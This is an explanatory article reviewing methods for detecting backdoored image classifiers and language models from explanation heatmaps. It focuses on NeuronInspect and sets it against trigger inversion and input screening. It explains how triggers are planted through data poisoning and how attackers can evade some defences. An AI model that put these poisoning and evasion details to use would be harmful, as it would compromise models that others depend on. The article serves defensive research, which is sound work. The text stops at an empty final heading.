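# Detecting trojaned neural networks from the sparseness, smoothness and persistence of their explanation heatmaps

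## Trojaned classifiers and explanation heatmaps

A trojaned classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary inputs correctly but outputs a label chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the label it produces is the target label. Training a large network is expensive, so many users outsource the training or download a finished model, and then have to trust that whoever made it did not add a backdoor.

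One way to check a classifier for a trojan is to inspect its explanation heatmaps, which show how much each pixel of an image matters to the score for one label. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) proposed that the heatmap for the trojan's target label is unusually compact and nearly the same from image to image, even when no image contains the trigger.

### Planting a backdoor

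In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the standard way to trojan a classifier by data poisoning. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on a copy of each, gives the copies the target label, and trains the network on the mixture. The altered copies have little in common except the trigger, so the network learns to connect the trigger with the target label while it learns the real task from the other images.

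Gu and colleagues' main example was a detector for US traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and they labeled the poisoned stop signs as speed limits. Depending on the sticker, the trained networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

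A single formula describes the stamping:

x′ = x(1 − m) + p m

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern and m is a mask that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For a patch trigger such as the Post-it, m is 1 on a few adjacent pixels and 0 everywhere else.

A blended trigger has a small constant mask over the whole image. If a white pattern of brightness 255 covers a dark pixel of brightness 40, a patch turns the pixel fully white, while a blend with m = 0.2 raises it only to 83, which a viewer may not notice. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended trigger and tested it on face recognition. With about 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned ones were enough for an attack success rate (the share of inputs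 carrying the trigger that receive the target label) above 80%. With a pair of purple sunglasses as a patch-like trigger, 57 poisoned images brought the rate above 90%. The attacker can also blend the sunglasses faintly into the training photographs, which somebody might inspect, and wear them at full strength later.

A person checking the data could notice a relabelled image, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. Clean-label attacks avoid this by keeping the correct labels on the poisoned images. These attacks usually need more poisoned images but assume a less powerful attacker, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

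### Why an accuracy test does not help

A buyer normally tests a model on images that the trainer never saw. None of them contains the trigger, so the test never sets off the backdoor. The traffic-sign network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, and the flower version did slightly better than the honest network. The bomb version's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the honest network, but a buyer would not have the honest network to compare it with.

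In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) got a closer match with German traffic signs. The trojaned model had 96.51% accuracy on clean images, compared with 96.83% for the same model without the trojan, and the attack succeeded 97.40% of the time. Testing on more clean images would not reveal the trojan. The inspector would have to guess the trigger pattern, and the number of possible patterns is enormous.

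Wang and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes computed to make a network misread one particular image. Adversarial changes work on models that nobody has tampered with, but they generally fail when copied to another image. A backdoor trigger works on almost any image because the network learned to respond to it during training.

### Scores, gradients and heatmaps

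A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label, and a final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels measures how fast the logit changes with a small change in each pixel. These values, arranged in a grid, form a heatmap. Every label has a logit for every image, so a photograph of a stop sign has a heatmap for "speed limit" as well as for "stop", even though the network would not choose "speed limit". The search for a target label depends on this, because the inspector can draw and compare the heatmaps for all the labels.

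Gradient saliency, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), treats the network as roughly linear around the given image. A pixel's importance is the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels, and one backward pass yields the whole map. NeuronInspect's heatmap is a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Both methods use the gradient of a label's logit, not its probability, because the probability can rise merely when other labels' scores fall.

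*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, a method that can detect important inputs the plain gradient misses. For example, if an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, so the input seems irrelevant even though it produced the entire output. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. The resulting importances add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images. Each map takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

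Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels. That layer's feature maps record where in the image learned features occur. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 cells for two of the standard networks of the time), so software enlarges it to the size of the image.

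These differences matter for backdoor detection because an odd-looking map may come from the explanation method rather than from a trojan. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that raw pixel-level saliency maps tend to be noisy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of feature attribution methods, warns that the results of some gradient-based methods change so abruptly between neighbouring inputs that they are unstable in practice, which makes it harder to measure how steady a map is.

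Selvaraju and colleagues raise a more serious problem. In their photograph of a cat and a dog, maps made from modified pixel gradients looked nearly identical for the two labels. A detector that compares labels can still work if the clean labels' maps resemble one another and the target label's map does not. It fails if the target label's map also follows the edges of whatever is in the picture, because the maps then don't differ enough to reveal the trojan.

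### Three different detection tasks

"Backdoor detection" can mean three jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

Someone who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. Activation Clustering, for instance, groups the training images by the activity they cause inside the network and looks for a group that is separate from the rest. According to NIST, such methods work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and worse against stealthy poisoning.

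Someone who operates a model can use SentiNet to check each incoming image for a trigger. According to *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), SentiNet uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to cut out the region that decided an image's label, pastes that region onto clean images and checks whether the model misclassifies them too. This kind of check can find a trigger only after an attacker has sent an image containing it.

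NeuronInspect is a method for deciding whether a finished model is trojaned before anybody relies on it. Researchers' labels somewhat blur the line between this task and other defences. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) groups training-set checks and input checks together as data-level defences, while Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguish between finding malicious samples, detecting a backdoor in the model and removing it. Heatmaps can also make checking inputs and checking models seem like the same task, because both SentiNet and NeuronInspect use them. A heatmap that highlights a sticker in a triggered photograph is good evidence for an input check, but it does not establish that the same model's heatmaps look strange on photographs without the sticker.

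The model inspector has the model's weights, and so can compute any gradient, along with a few clean, correctly labelled images. The inspector does not have the trigger, the poisoned data or the target label, and the model may have no backdoor at all. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, concentrated on this setting from the start because it matches how organisations acquire models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that a buyer often has little or no view of the data and process behind a model.

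A defence that needs only a model and a few labelled samples has to assume something about what backdoors are like. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) criticise the whole class of such defences for this in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. NeuronInspect assumes that the target label's heatmaps resemble each other across images, while its main competitor assumes that the trigger is small.

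### Trigger inversion, the method to beat

Neural Cleanse, the competing method, tries to reconstruct the trigger by finding the smallest single change that makes the classifier assign every image to a given label. For a clean label, this change has to be large because it must override what each image actually shows. For the attacker's target label, it is at most as large as the trigger, which already has this effect.

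The method treats each label in turn as the suspect. It takes the stamping formula, with m and p now unknown, and searches for the values that minimise

loss(suspect label, model's output on x(1 − m) + p m) + λ · (sum of m)

over the clean images. The first term is small when the altered images receive the suspect label. The second penalises a large mask, and the program adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the images still flip. Searches of this kind go by the name of trigger inversion. Once every label has a candidate trigger, an outlier test flags any label whose mask is abnormally small.

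On the German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues planted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, whose mask sums to 16. The search returned a mask in the same place, summing to 14.71. With a blended trigger, there is almost no guarantee that the target label needs only a small alteration, because a mask of 0.2 everywhere on the same 32-by-32 images sums to about 205. Jia and colleagues found that an attacker who controls training can also evade the method by lowering the learning rate on the poisoned data.

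Huang and colleagues objected mainly to Neural Cleanse's computing time, and to its poor reconstruction of large triggers and of backdoors with several targets. Neural Cleanse runs a full optimisation for every label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, this took Wang and colleagues 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all, though stopping unpromising searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours. Their most complex models took up to 17 days. NeuronInspect's heatmaps need only backward passes. Huang and colleagues timed NeuronInspect at 54 seconds and Neural Cleanse at 557 seconds on a traffic-sign model with 43 labels.

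A tenfold saving is useful, but researchers did not abandon the older method, trigger inversion. Reviewing several years of TrojAI's competitive rounds, Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew larger.

### Counting the errors

A missed detection is a trojaned model that the inspector passes as clean. A false alarm is either a clean model flagged as trojaned or a wrong label flagged in a model that really is trojaned. The results for Neural Cleanse show why these two kinds of false alarm should be distinguished. Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned models and their clean counterparts, and it classified all of them correctly. But in the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 other labels along with the attacker's target, and in another model it flagged one extra label. Wang and colleagues consider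 this harmless because those labels really are easier to attack than the rest. That is reasonable if the owner only wants a warning, but less so if the owner wants to know which label the attacker targeted.

Both error counts depend on where the inspector sets the threshold for suspicion. AUC, short for area under the curve, does not. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. If three trojaned models score 5, 4 and 1.5, and two clean ones score 1.8 and 1.2, then five of the six pairs of a trojaned and a clean model are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of 2, the same detector misses one of the three trojaned models and raises no false alarms.

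These figures mean little unless the test includes enough clean models. Abad and colleagues say that one of the field's main gaps is poor reporting of how defences behave when there is no attack. Clean models also differ in how suspicious they look, partly because some contain natural triggers, which are patterns that flip the label although nobody planted them.

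## Heatmaps of images that carry the trigger

The trigger makes a trojaned classifier output the target label, so when an image contains the trigger, a heatmap for that label should highlight the trigger and little else. The heatmap should also look much the same across images, since they have only the trigger in common. Images with the trigger should therefore be the easiest case for detecting a trojan from heatmaps.

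### How much the trigger changes the heatmap

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect directly in *TrojanZoo*. TrojanZoo is a software platform for running backdoor attacks and defences against each other. They used one benign classifier, one trojaned classifier and 100 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with a copy that carried an opaque trigger. For every image, they computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for its original label and for the target label. They then summed the absolute differences between the heatmaps of the two images in each pair and divided by the image size.

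| | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Benign model | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Trojaned model | 0.63% | 8.52% |

If heatmap values run from 0 to 1, switching about one pixel in twelve from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest unchanged gives a distance of 8.52%.

The benign model is a control for the possibility that a conspicuous patch draws any classifier's heatmap towards itself. The patch changed the benign model's heatmap for the target label by only 0.12%. In the trojaned model, the patch mainly affected the heatmap for the target label, and the heatmap for the original label changed less than a thirteenth as much.

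The effect is large, but the experiment used only one pair of models, so we can't tell how much the figure varies between trojaned models or how a blended trigger would change it. The distance also doesn't measure where the heatmap moved, so a map that scattered across the background could score as high as one that concentrated on the trigger. Pang and colleagues call the approach promising and leave open whether an attacker could adapt to it. They also tested NeuronInspect, which works without triggered images, and it did much worse.

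### Whether the heatmap finds the trigger

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) examined which parts of an image the heatmaps highlight. They did this to evaluate explanation methods, not to detect trojans. A heatmap is usually hard to check because nobody knows which pixels decided the classification, but experimenters who planted the trigger themselves do know.

The researchers made 36 trojaned models by altering three standard image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) in twelve ways each. Half of the models had a single target label, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target labels, each with its own trigger. The researchers drew 100 photographs from ImageNet and used those that a model classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. An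 edge-detection program then drew a rectangle around the most prominent part of each heatmap.

Lin and colleagues scored the rectangle in three ways:

- Intersection over union is the area that the rectangle and the trigger share, divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. A 60-by-60 rectangle that completely contains a 40-by-40 trigger scores 0.44.
- The recovering rate tests whether the rectangle contains what mattered. The program replaces the pixels inside it with those of the clean image, and the rate is the share of images that return to their true label.
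- The recovering difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the clean image after this repair, so lower is better.

The table gives the recovering rate for all seven methods on VGG-16, with the grey square in the corner.

| Method | How it makes the heatmap | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Plain gradient of the output | 73% | 45% | 24% |
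| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back | 88% | 40% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted feature maps from the last convolutional layer | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | 88% | 45% | 37% |
| Occlusion | Slides a window over the image and records how the output changes | 65% | 34% | 45% |
| Feature ablation | Alters the image one block at a time | 94% | 71% | 64% |
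| LIME | Hides parts of the image many times and fits a linear model to the outputs | 98% | 75% | 60% |

Every method did worse on the larger squares than on the smallest one. On VGG-16, the plain gradient highlighted only the edges of a large square, so the repair left the middle of the square in place and the model often still output the target label. In one photograph of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner, the heatmap highlighted the hay.

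Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME could find the entire trigger with high confidence. It had the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 multiple-target models, and it recovered every image on 10 of the multiple-target models. Its intersection over union ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Because the two recovery measures do not penalise a rectangle for being too big, LIME's success shows only that its rectangles usually contained the trigger, not that they outlined it. A rectangle around the whole photograph would restore every pixel and score perfectly on both measures.

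That distinction hardly matters for removing a trigger, but it matters a good deal for recognising a trojan by how compact the heatmap is, because an oversized highlight around a small trigger isn't compact. For example, on ResNet-50 with the smallest square trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had a recovering rate of 100% but an intersection over union of 0.16.

Guided backpropagation is the closest of the seven methods to NeuronInspect's heatmap, since both discard negative gradients during the backward pass. Its intersection over union ranged from 0.26 to 0.75 across the 36 models, and its recovering rate from 14% to 92%. Even when the image contains the trigger, this kind of map locates it well on some models and badly on others. LIME would be hard to use instead in a detector that needs a map for every label because, like occlusion and feature ablation, it runs the model on many altered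 copies of each image. Feature ablation, the slowest, took more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16.

### Screening incoming images

A rough heatmap can still be useful if something else checks the region it picks out. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this principle to check inputs.

SentiNet first isolates the suspected trigger region. On a trojaned face-recognition model, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted person covered both the trigger and the real face, so SentiNet also uses heatmaps for two other labels. To choose them, it cuts the image into segments, classifies each segment separately, and takes the two most confident labels other than the predicted one. It then keeps the area where the predicted label's heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum and subtracts the corresponding areas for the other two labels. The remaining area should be mostly trigger.

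SentiNet then pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many switch to the suspicious label. A large region might cause errors just by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same place and records the model's average confidence. A trigger changes the label of many images, while noise of the same size leaves the model fairly confident. SentiNet sets the boundary between normal and suspicious results using only clean images, so it needs no examples of an attack.

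On the face-recognition model, the trigger fooled the classifier in 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 365 of those, or 99.2%. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of clean images. The results were weaker on the road-sign network from the *BadNets* work, where the trigger was a flower sticker. SentiNet caught 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs (13.1%). Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to coarser heatmaps, since Grad-CAM used a 12-by-12 grid on the road-sign network and a 16-by-16 grid on the face model. Coarser maps make the cut-out region more likely to include parts of the sign itself.

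The SentiNet paper also tests attacks on its own defence. Noise added to the whole image could produce almost any desired heatmap, but noise confined to a patch changed the heatmap only near that patch. Altering the patch to make its heatmap fainter also made it fool the classifier less often. This suggests that a patch cannot easily be both effective and undetectable with Grad-CAM. However, the experiment used an untampered classifier and a patch computed to fool it. An attacker who trains the model has more freedom, because they can change the network as well as the patch. SentiNet also assumes that the trigger occupies one small area, so it cannot handle a blended trigger.

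### Sorting the training images

Heatmaps can also help find poisoned images in a training set. In a class that an attacker has poisoned, the network recognises some images by their content and others by the trigger. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, separated the two groups by comparing their heatmaps.

Their heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a label's score back through the network. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons in the layer before, keeping the total the same. The shares that reach the pixels form the heatmap. Schulth and colleagues kept the pixels that made up the top 99% of the total, then sorted the heatmaps into two groups with k-means, which assigns each item to the group with the nearest average.

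They measured nearness with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two highlighted areas and ignores their position and rotation. They needed this because they had put the trigger, a 3-by-3-pixel yellow-green sticker, at random positions near the middle of German traffic signs, which produces heatmaps that have the same shape but do not match pixel by pixel.

The attack relabelled 50 km/h signs as 80 km/h. The table compares heatmap clustering with Activation Clustering, which applies k-means to the network's internal activations rather than to heatmaps.

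| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned images found by heatmaps | Clean images flagged by heatmaps | Poisoned images found by activations | Clean images flagged by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.1% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

The heatmaps were clearly better at a poisoning rate of 5% but useless at 2%, even though the attack still worked every time. The method failed at 2% (last row) because k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out about Activation Clustering. At 2% it split the clean images roughly in half and missed the few poisoned ones.

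Heatmap clustering also detected clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct. When at least 5% of the class was poisoned, it found more than 96% of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. It did worse on fainter stickers. With a third of the class poisoned and the faintest sticker, it found 58% of the poisoned images, although that attack succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Schulth and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew which class to examine, and the method takes far longer to run than Activation Clustering.

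### Trigger words in language models

The same pattern appears in text, where a trigger can be a single word. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examines versions of the language model BERT that classify reviews as positive or negative. In one example, adding the word "entirely" to the front of a glowing film review made the model classify it as negative.

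BERT processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to all the tokens in the sentence, and these determine how much information the token receives from each. In some heads, most tokens have their largest weight on the same token. In one head, that token in the film review was "brilliant" before the trigger was added and "entirely" afterward. Lyu and colleagues call this shift attention focus drifting.

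They counted how many models had at least one head that drifted, and sorted the heads by what they had focused on before. On the IMDB film reviews:

| Original focus of the head | Trojaned models with drift | Clean models with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative words | 79% | 10% |
| Separators, such as full stops | 86% | 1% |
| Other words | 81% | 18% |

The other three collections of reviews gave similar results. Drift in heads that had focused on separators was the best indicator, appearing in 80% to 93% of trojaned models and at most 1% of clean ones. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) used a stricter definition, which requires most tokens to give the trigger a large weight. About 94% of the 95 trojaned models had such a head, and none of the 94 clean models did.

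A large attention weight does not prove that a token affected the answer, so Lyu and colleagues also measured each weight's influence on the output, using a form of integrated gradients applied to the weights instead of pixels. The trigger was dominant by this measure too. The drift occurred mainly in the last few layers, and many heads in trojaned models did not drift at all. On IMDB, an average of about 47 heads per trojaned model focused on separators, and about 14 of those shifted their attention to the trigger.

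This evidence is much broader than TrojanZoo's single pair of models because it comes from whole populations of trojaned and clean models. In one collection, 28% of the clean models had a head whose focus moved from an ordinary word to the trigger, although nobody had trained them to respond to it. An unusual focus on one token is therefore not enough to show that a model is trojaned.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer result for models that handle images and text together. In Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, the trigger was the word "image" or "images", and the paper's attribution method ranked it the most influential part of the input in 499 of 500 cases. Removing the top-ranked word cleared the alarm in 491 of them. In BLIP, which matches captions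 to pictures, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like an ordinary "o". The method picked the word containing it in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, and removing or correcting that word cleared the alarm in 1,318.

A separate anomaly detector monitoring the model's internal activity raised the alarm, and the attribution explains that detector's score rather than the model's answer. A trigger that causes the anomaly should rank first in an explanation of it, so the result of 499 out of 500 is less surprising than it may seem. Picking one word out of a sentence is also easier than outlining a patch in a photograph. Still, the attribution gives the person investigating an alarm a specific word to test.

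### Without the trigger

All of these results depend on having the trigger, either because the researchers inserted it or because it was already in an incoming image or a training set. Someone who inspects a finished model but doesn't have the trigger cannot make these heatmaps.

An inspector who lacks the trigger could try to recover it through trigger inversion, but finding a working trigger already reveals the backdoor, and the inspector then has little need for the heatmap.

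The inspector can still compute the target label's heatmap on a clean photograph, but there is no trigger for it to highlight. TrojanZoo's 8.52% measures how much the map changes when the trigger is added, so it doesn't show whether the map looked abnormal beforehand. If anything, such a large change suggests that the target label's Grad-CAM map on a clean image is quite different from the one on a triggered image.

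## Why clean images might reveal the trigger

To work on clean images, NeuronInspect has to detect traces that the trigger left in the network's weights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary saliency map of a clean image is unlikely to show these traces, so they changed the standard computation to bring them out. They call the result rectified saliency.

### How NeuronInspect computes its heatmaps

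The inspector starts with a few clean images and repeats four steps for every image and every label:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the logits, leaving out the softmax.
2. Choose a label and work backwards from its logit, layer by layer, to find how much each pixel affects it.
3. Set negative gradients to zero along the way.
4. Keep the resulting grid of values as the heatmap for that image and label.

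Ten images and 43 traffic-sign labels would give 430 heatmaps. Explaining only the predicted label would take much less computation, but the inspector would then see the target label's heatmap only on images that belong to that label.

Huang and colleagues leave out the softmax because it ties the labels together, as the formula for its gradient shows. If label y has probability p and logit z, then

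gradient of p = p × (gradient of z − average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities)

Suppose the network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.999 for "stop" and 0.0001 for "speed limit". The weighted average is almost entirely the gradient for "stop", so the "speed limit" map would include the "stop" map with its sign reversed. The factor p would also make the map ten thousand times fainter. The gradient of the logit avoids both problems.

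The clipping in step 3 is meant to keep only the pixels that raise the label's score. Suppose the "speed limit" logit is 3a − 2b, where a is the output of a unit that responds to one corner of the image and b is the output of a unit that responds to a red rim. If both units are active, the plain gradient sends a signal of 3 back through the corner unit and −2 through the rim unit, so the map highlights both the corner and the rim. Clipping discards the −2, so the map highlights only the corner.

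### The argument in four premises

Huang and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the method needs four things to be true:

1. The trigger raises the target label's logit on almost any image.
2. That dependence shows in the gradient on clean images.
3. The gradient is concentrated where the trigger goes.
4. No untargeted label has a map like this.

A poster by Huang and colleagues describes the target label's maps as "sparse, centralized and unique", while the paper uses "smooth" and "persistent" instead of the last two words. "Unique" and "persistent" mean different things. A persistent map stays the same from image to image, but it identifies the target only if the other labels' maps don't also stay the same.

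### Does the trigger raise the target logit?

Ordinary triggers almost certainly raise the target label's logit. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) tested four kinds of backdoor on small colour photographs, and each attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. However, success shows only that the target logit ended up highest. A trigger could also achieve that by lowering the other logits, and then the target label's own heatmap would not show the trigger.

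Some attempts to plant a backdoor fail. Abad and colleagues varied the trigger's size, colour and position. When they enlarged a black square from 6% to 8% of the image, the attack's success rate on one network rose from 40% to over 90%. On another set of photographs, triggers in the corners mostly failed. These failures don't weaken the argument, because a backdoor that doesn't work hardly needs detecting.

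Attacks without a fixed pattern are more of a problem. Zheng and colleagues tested four attacks, two of which are of this kind. One makes triggers that do not work on other images, and the other slightly warps the whole picture. To see whether triggers work on their own, the researchers fed heatmaps of triggered images back into the network as input. The network generally reached the same decision from the heatmap alone when the trigger was a BadNets patch, but its decision changed considerably with the image-specific and warping triggers. This suggests that those two triggers need the rest of the image to work. If so, no single pattern raises the target logit on every image, and there may be no constant pattern for a clean-image heatmap to show.

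### Two toy models

It's much less certain that the dependence shows in the gradient on clean images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the trigger is a white square of 9 pixels, and s is the mean brightness of those 9 pixels. In the first toy model, the target logit contains the term

10 s

Each of the 9 pixels has a weight of 1/9 in s, so the gradient is 10/9 (about 1.11) on each of them and zero elsewhere. The gradient doesn't depend on s, so every image produces the same map. The map is sparse because it covers few pixels, smooth because those pixels are adjacent, and persistent because it is the same for every image. On a clean image with s = 0.5, adding the trigger would raise the term from 5 to 10, and the heatmap shows this sensitivity even without the trigger.

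In the second model, the target logit contains

20 ReLU(s − 0.9)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), used in most image classifiers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On the clean image, where s = 0.5, the number inside the brackets is −0.4, so the term is zero. Brightening the patch slightly leaves the term at zero, so the gradient there is also zero. With the trigger, s = 1, the term is 2 and the gradient on each pixel is 20/9, or about 2.22. The backdoor works, and a heatmap of the triggered image outlines the trigger exactly, but the clean image's heatmap doesn't show it at all.

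The models disagree because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas adding a trigger is a large change. The gradient predicts the trigger's effect only if the logit rises fairly steadily between the clean image and the triggered one.

Training somewhat favors the second model. Under the first, bright sky in the patch of a clean photograph (s = 0.9) adds 9 to the target logit, nearly as much as the trigger's 10. Clean training images have their correct labels, so confusing bright corners with the trigger increases the training loss. A threshold largely prevents this confusion.

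Real networks spread a backdoor over many units, and some of those units may respond weakly to ordinary images. If the logit contained s + 20 ReLU(s − 0.9), the gradient on the clean image would be 1/9 per pixel, about a twentieth of its value with the trigger. An inspector could see this gradient only if the image's ordinary content produced even weaker ones. An unusually bright image could also reveal the backdoor, since the second model's full gradient appears at s = 0.95 even without the trigger.

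### Clean-image heatmaps of real trojaned networks

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors, reports that the neurons responsible for a backdoor are dormant on clean images, so accuracy on those images does not depend on their weights. This is close to the second toy model. The paper also considers an attacker who expects the defender to prune dormant neurons and so puts the backdoor in neurons that clean images activate. That attack might make the backdoor easier to see in gradients, because its neurons are no longer dormant.

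Abad and colleagues trained clean and trojaned versions of four networks and drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for both the true label and the target label. On clean images, the heatmaps of three trojaned networks highlighted the same places as those of their clean counterparts, even for the target label, and the fourth network's differed slightly. The heatmaps moved to the trigger only when it was present, except in the fourth network, where the backdoor worked poorly. The test was somewhat biased towards finding no difference, because the researchers had frozen the feature-detecting layers of the first three networks during training. The clean and trojaned versions of these networks therefore produced the same feature maps and could differ only in how they weighted them.

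*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar pattern. For a clean image, the trojaned network's Grad-CAM maps showed little response for either the true or the target label. When the trigger was added, the target label's map highlighted it. Because Grad-CAM maps are coarse, neither experiment rules out a faint pixel-level trace.

A study of medical images by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, comes closer to testing pixel gradients. They added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. The network learned to use the tag as a shortcut. When the tag was added to other X-rays, the network chose "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, so the tag worked much like a trigger. The researchers then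 compared this network's heatmaps with those of a normal network on X-rays without the tag, and did the same for knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The table shows the structural similarity of the maps, which is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Dog breeds | 0.42 | 0.64 |

A high score means that the faulty network's maps look normal, which makes the fault harder for an inspector to detect. Guided backpropagation, which clips negative gradients much as NeuronInspect does, scored higher than the plain gradient every time. The plain gradient's low scores are harder to interpret, since noisy maps from two normal networks may also differ a lot. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut that the inspector did not already know about. In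 a trial with 200 people, participants who had not been warned about shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanations they saw.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a way to score all kinds of explanation methods on unknown shortcuts and argues that some may be effective. NeuronInspect also compares labels within one network, so it doesn't need a normal network for reference, an advantage that the X-ray comparison did not test.

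Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) argue in *Rethinking interpretation* that a heatmap of a single image cannot identify a backdoor when nobody knows whether the image contains the trigger. They instead combined gradients from many images into one pattern for each label. At every round, they shifted the images by that pattern to make the network favour the label. For the target labels of three trojaned networks, the final patterns contained visible traces of the trigger.

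This is not clear support for NeuronInspect, because the method keeps changing the images and can therefore reach inputs that switch on a dormant backdoor, while NeuronInspect computes the gradient only at the clean image. The search also takes about 19 minutes per pattern on VGG-16, which makes it closer to trigger inversion than to a quick heatmap. Akhtar and Jalwana tested only visible triggers.

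### Where the gradient falls

The third premise, that the gradient is concentrated where the trigger goes, fits a trigger that is a patch in a fixed place. If a blended trigger instead brightens all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 greyscale image, the first toy model becomes 10 times the mean of the whole image, so the gradient is about 0.01 at every pixel. The map is still smooth and persistent, and its values still add up to 10, but it isn't concentrated anywhere.

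A different problem arises if the attacker put the patch at random positions during training, because the network then has to recognise it anywhere. Any gradient on a clean image may fall wherever that image resembles the trigger, so the highlighted spot would be compact but would move from image to image.

For dark triggers, it also matters where the software clips negative values. Suppose the trigger is a black square and the target logit contains 10 ReLU(1 − s). The signal reaching the ReLU unit is +10, so clipping at the units lets it through, but the gradient on each pixel is −10/9 because the score rises as the pixels get darker. If the software also clips negative values at the pixels, the trigger disappears from the map. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether their software does this.

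### Whether other labels look different

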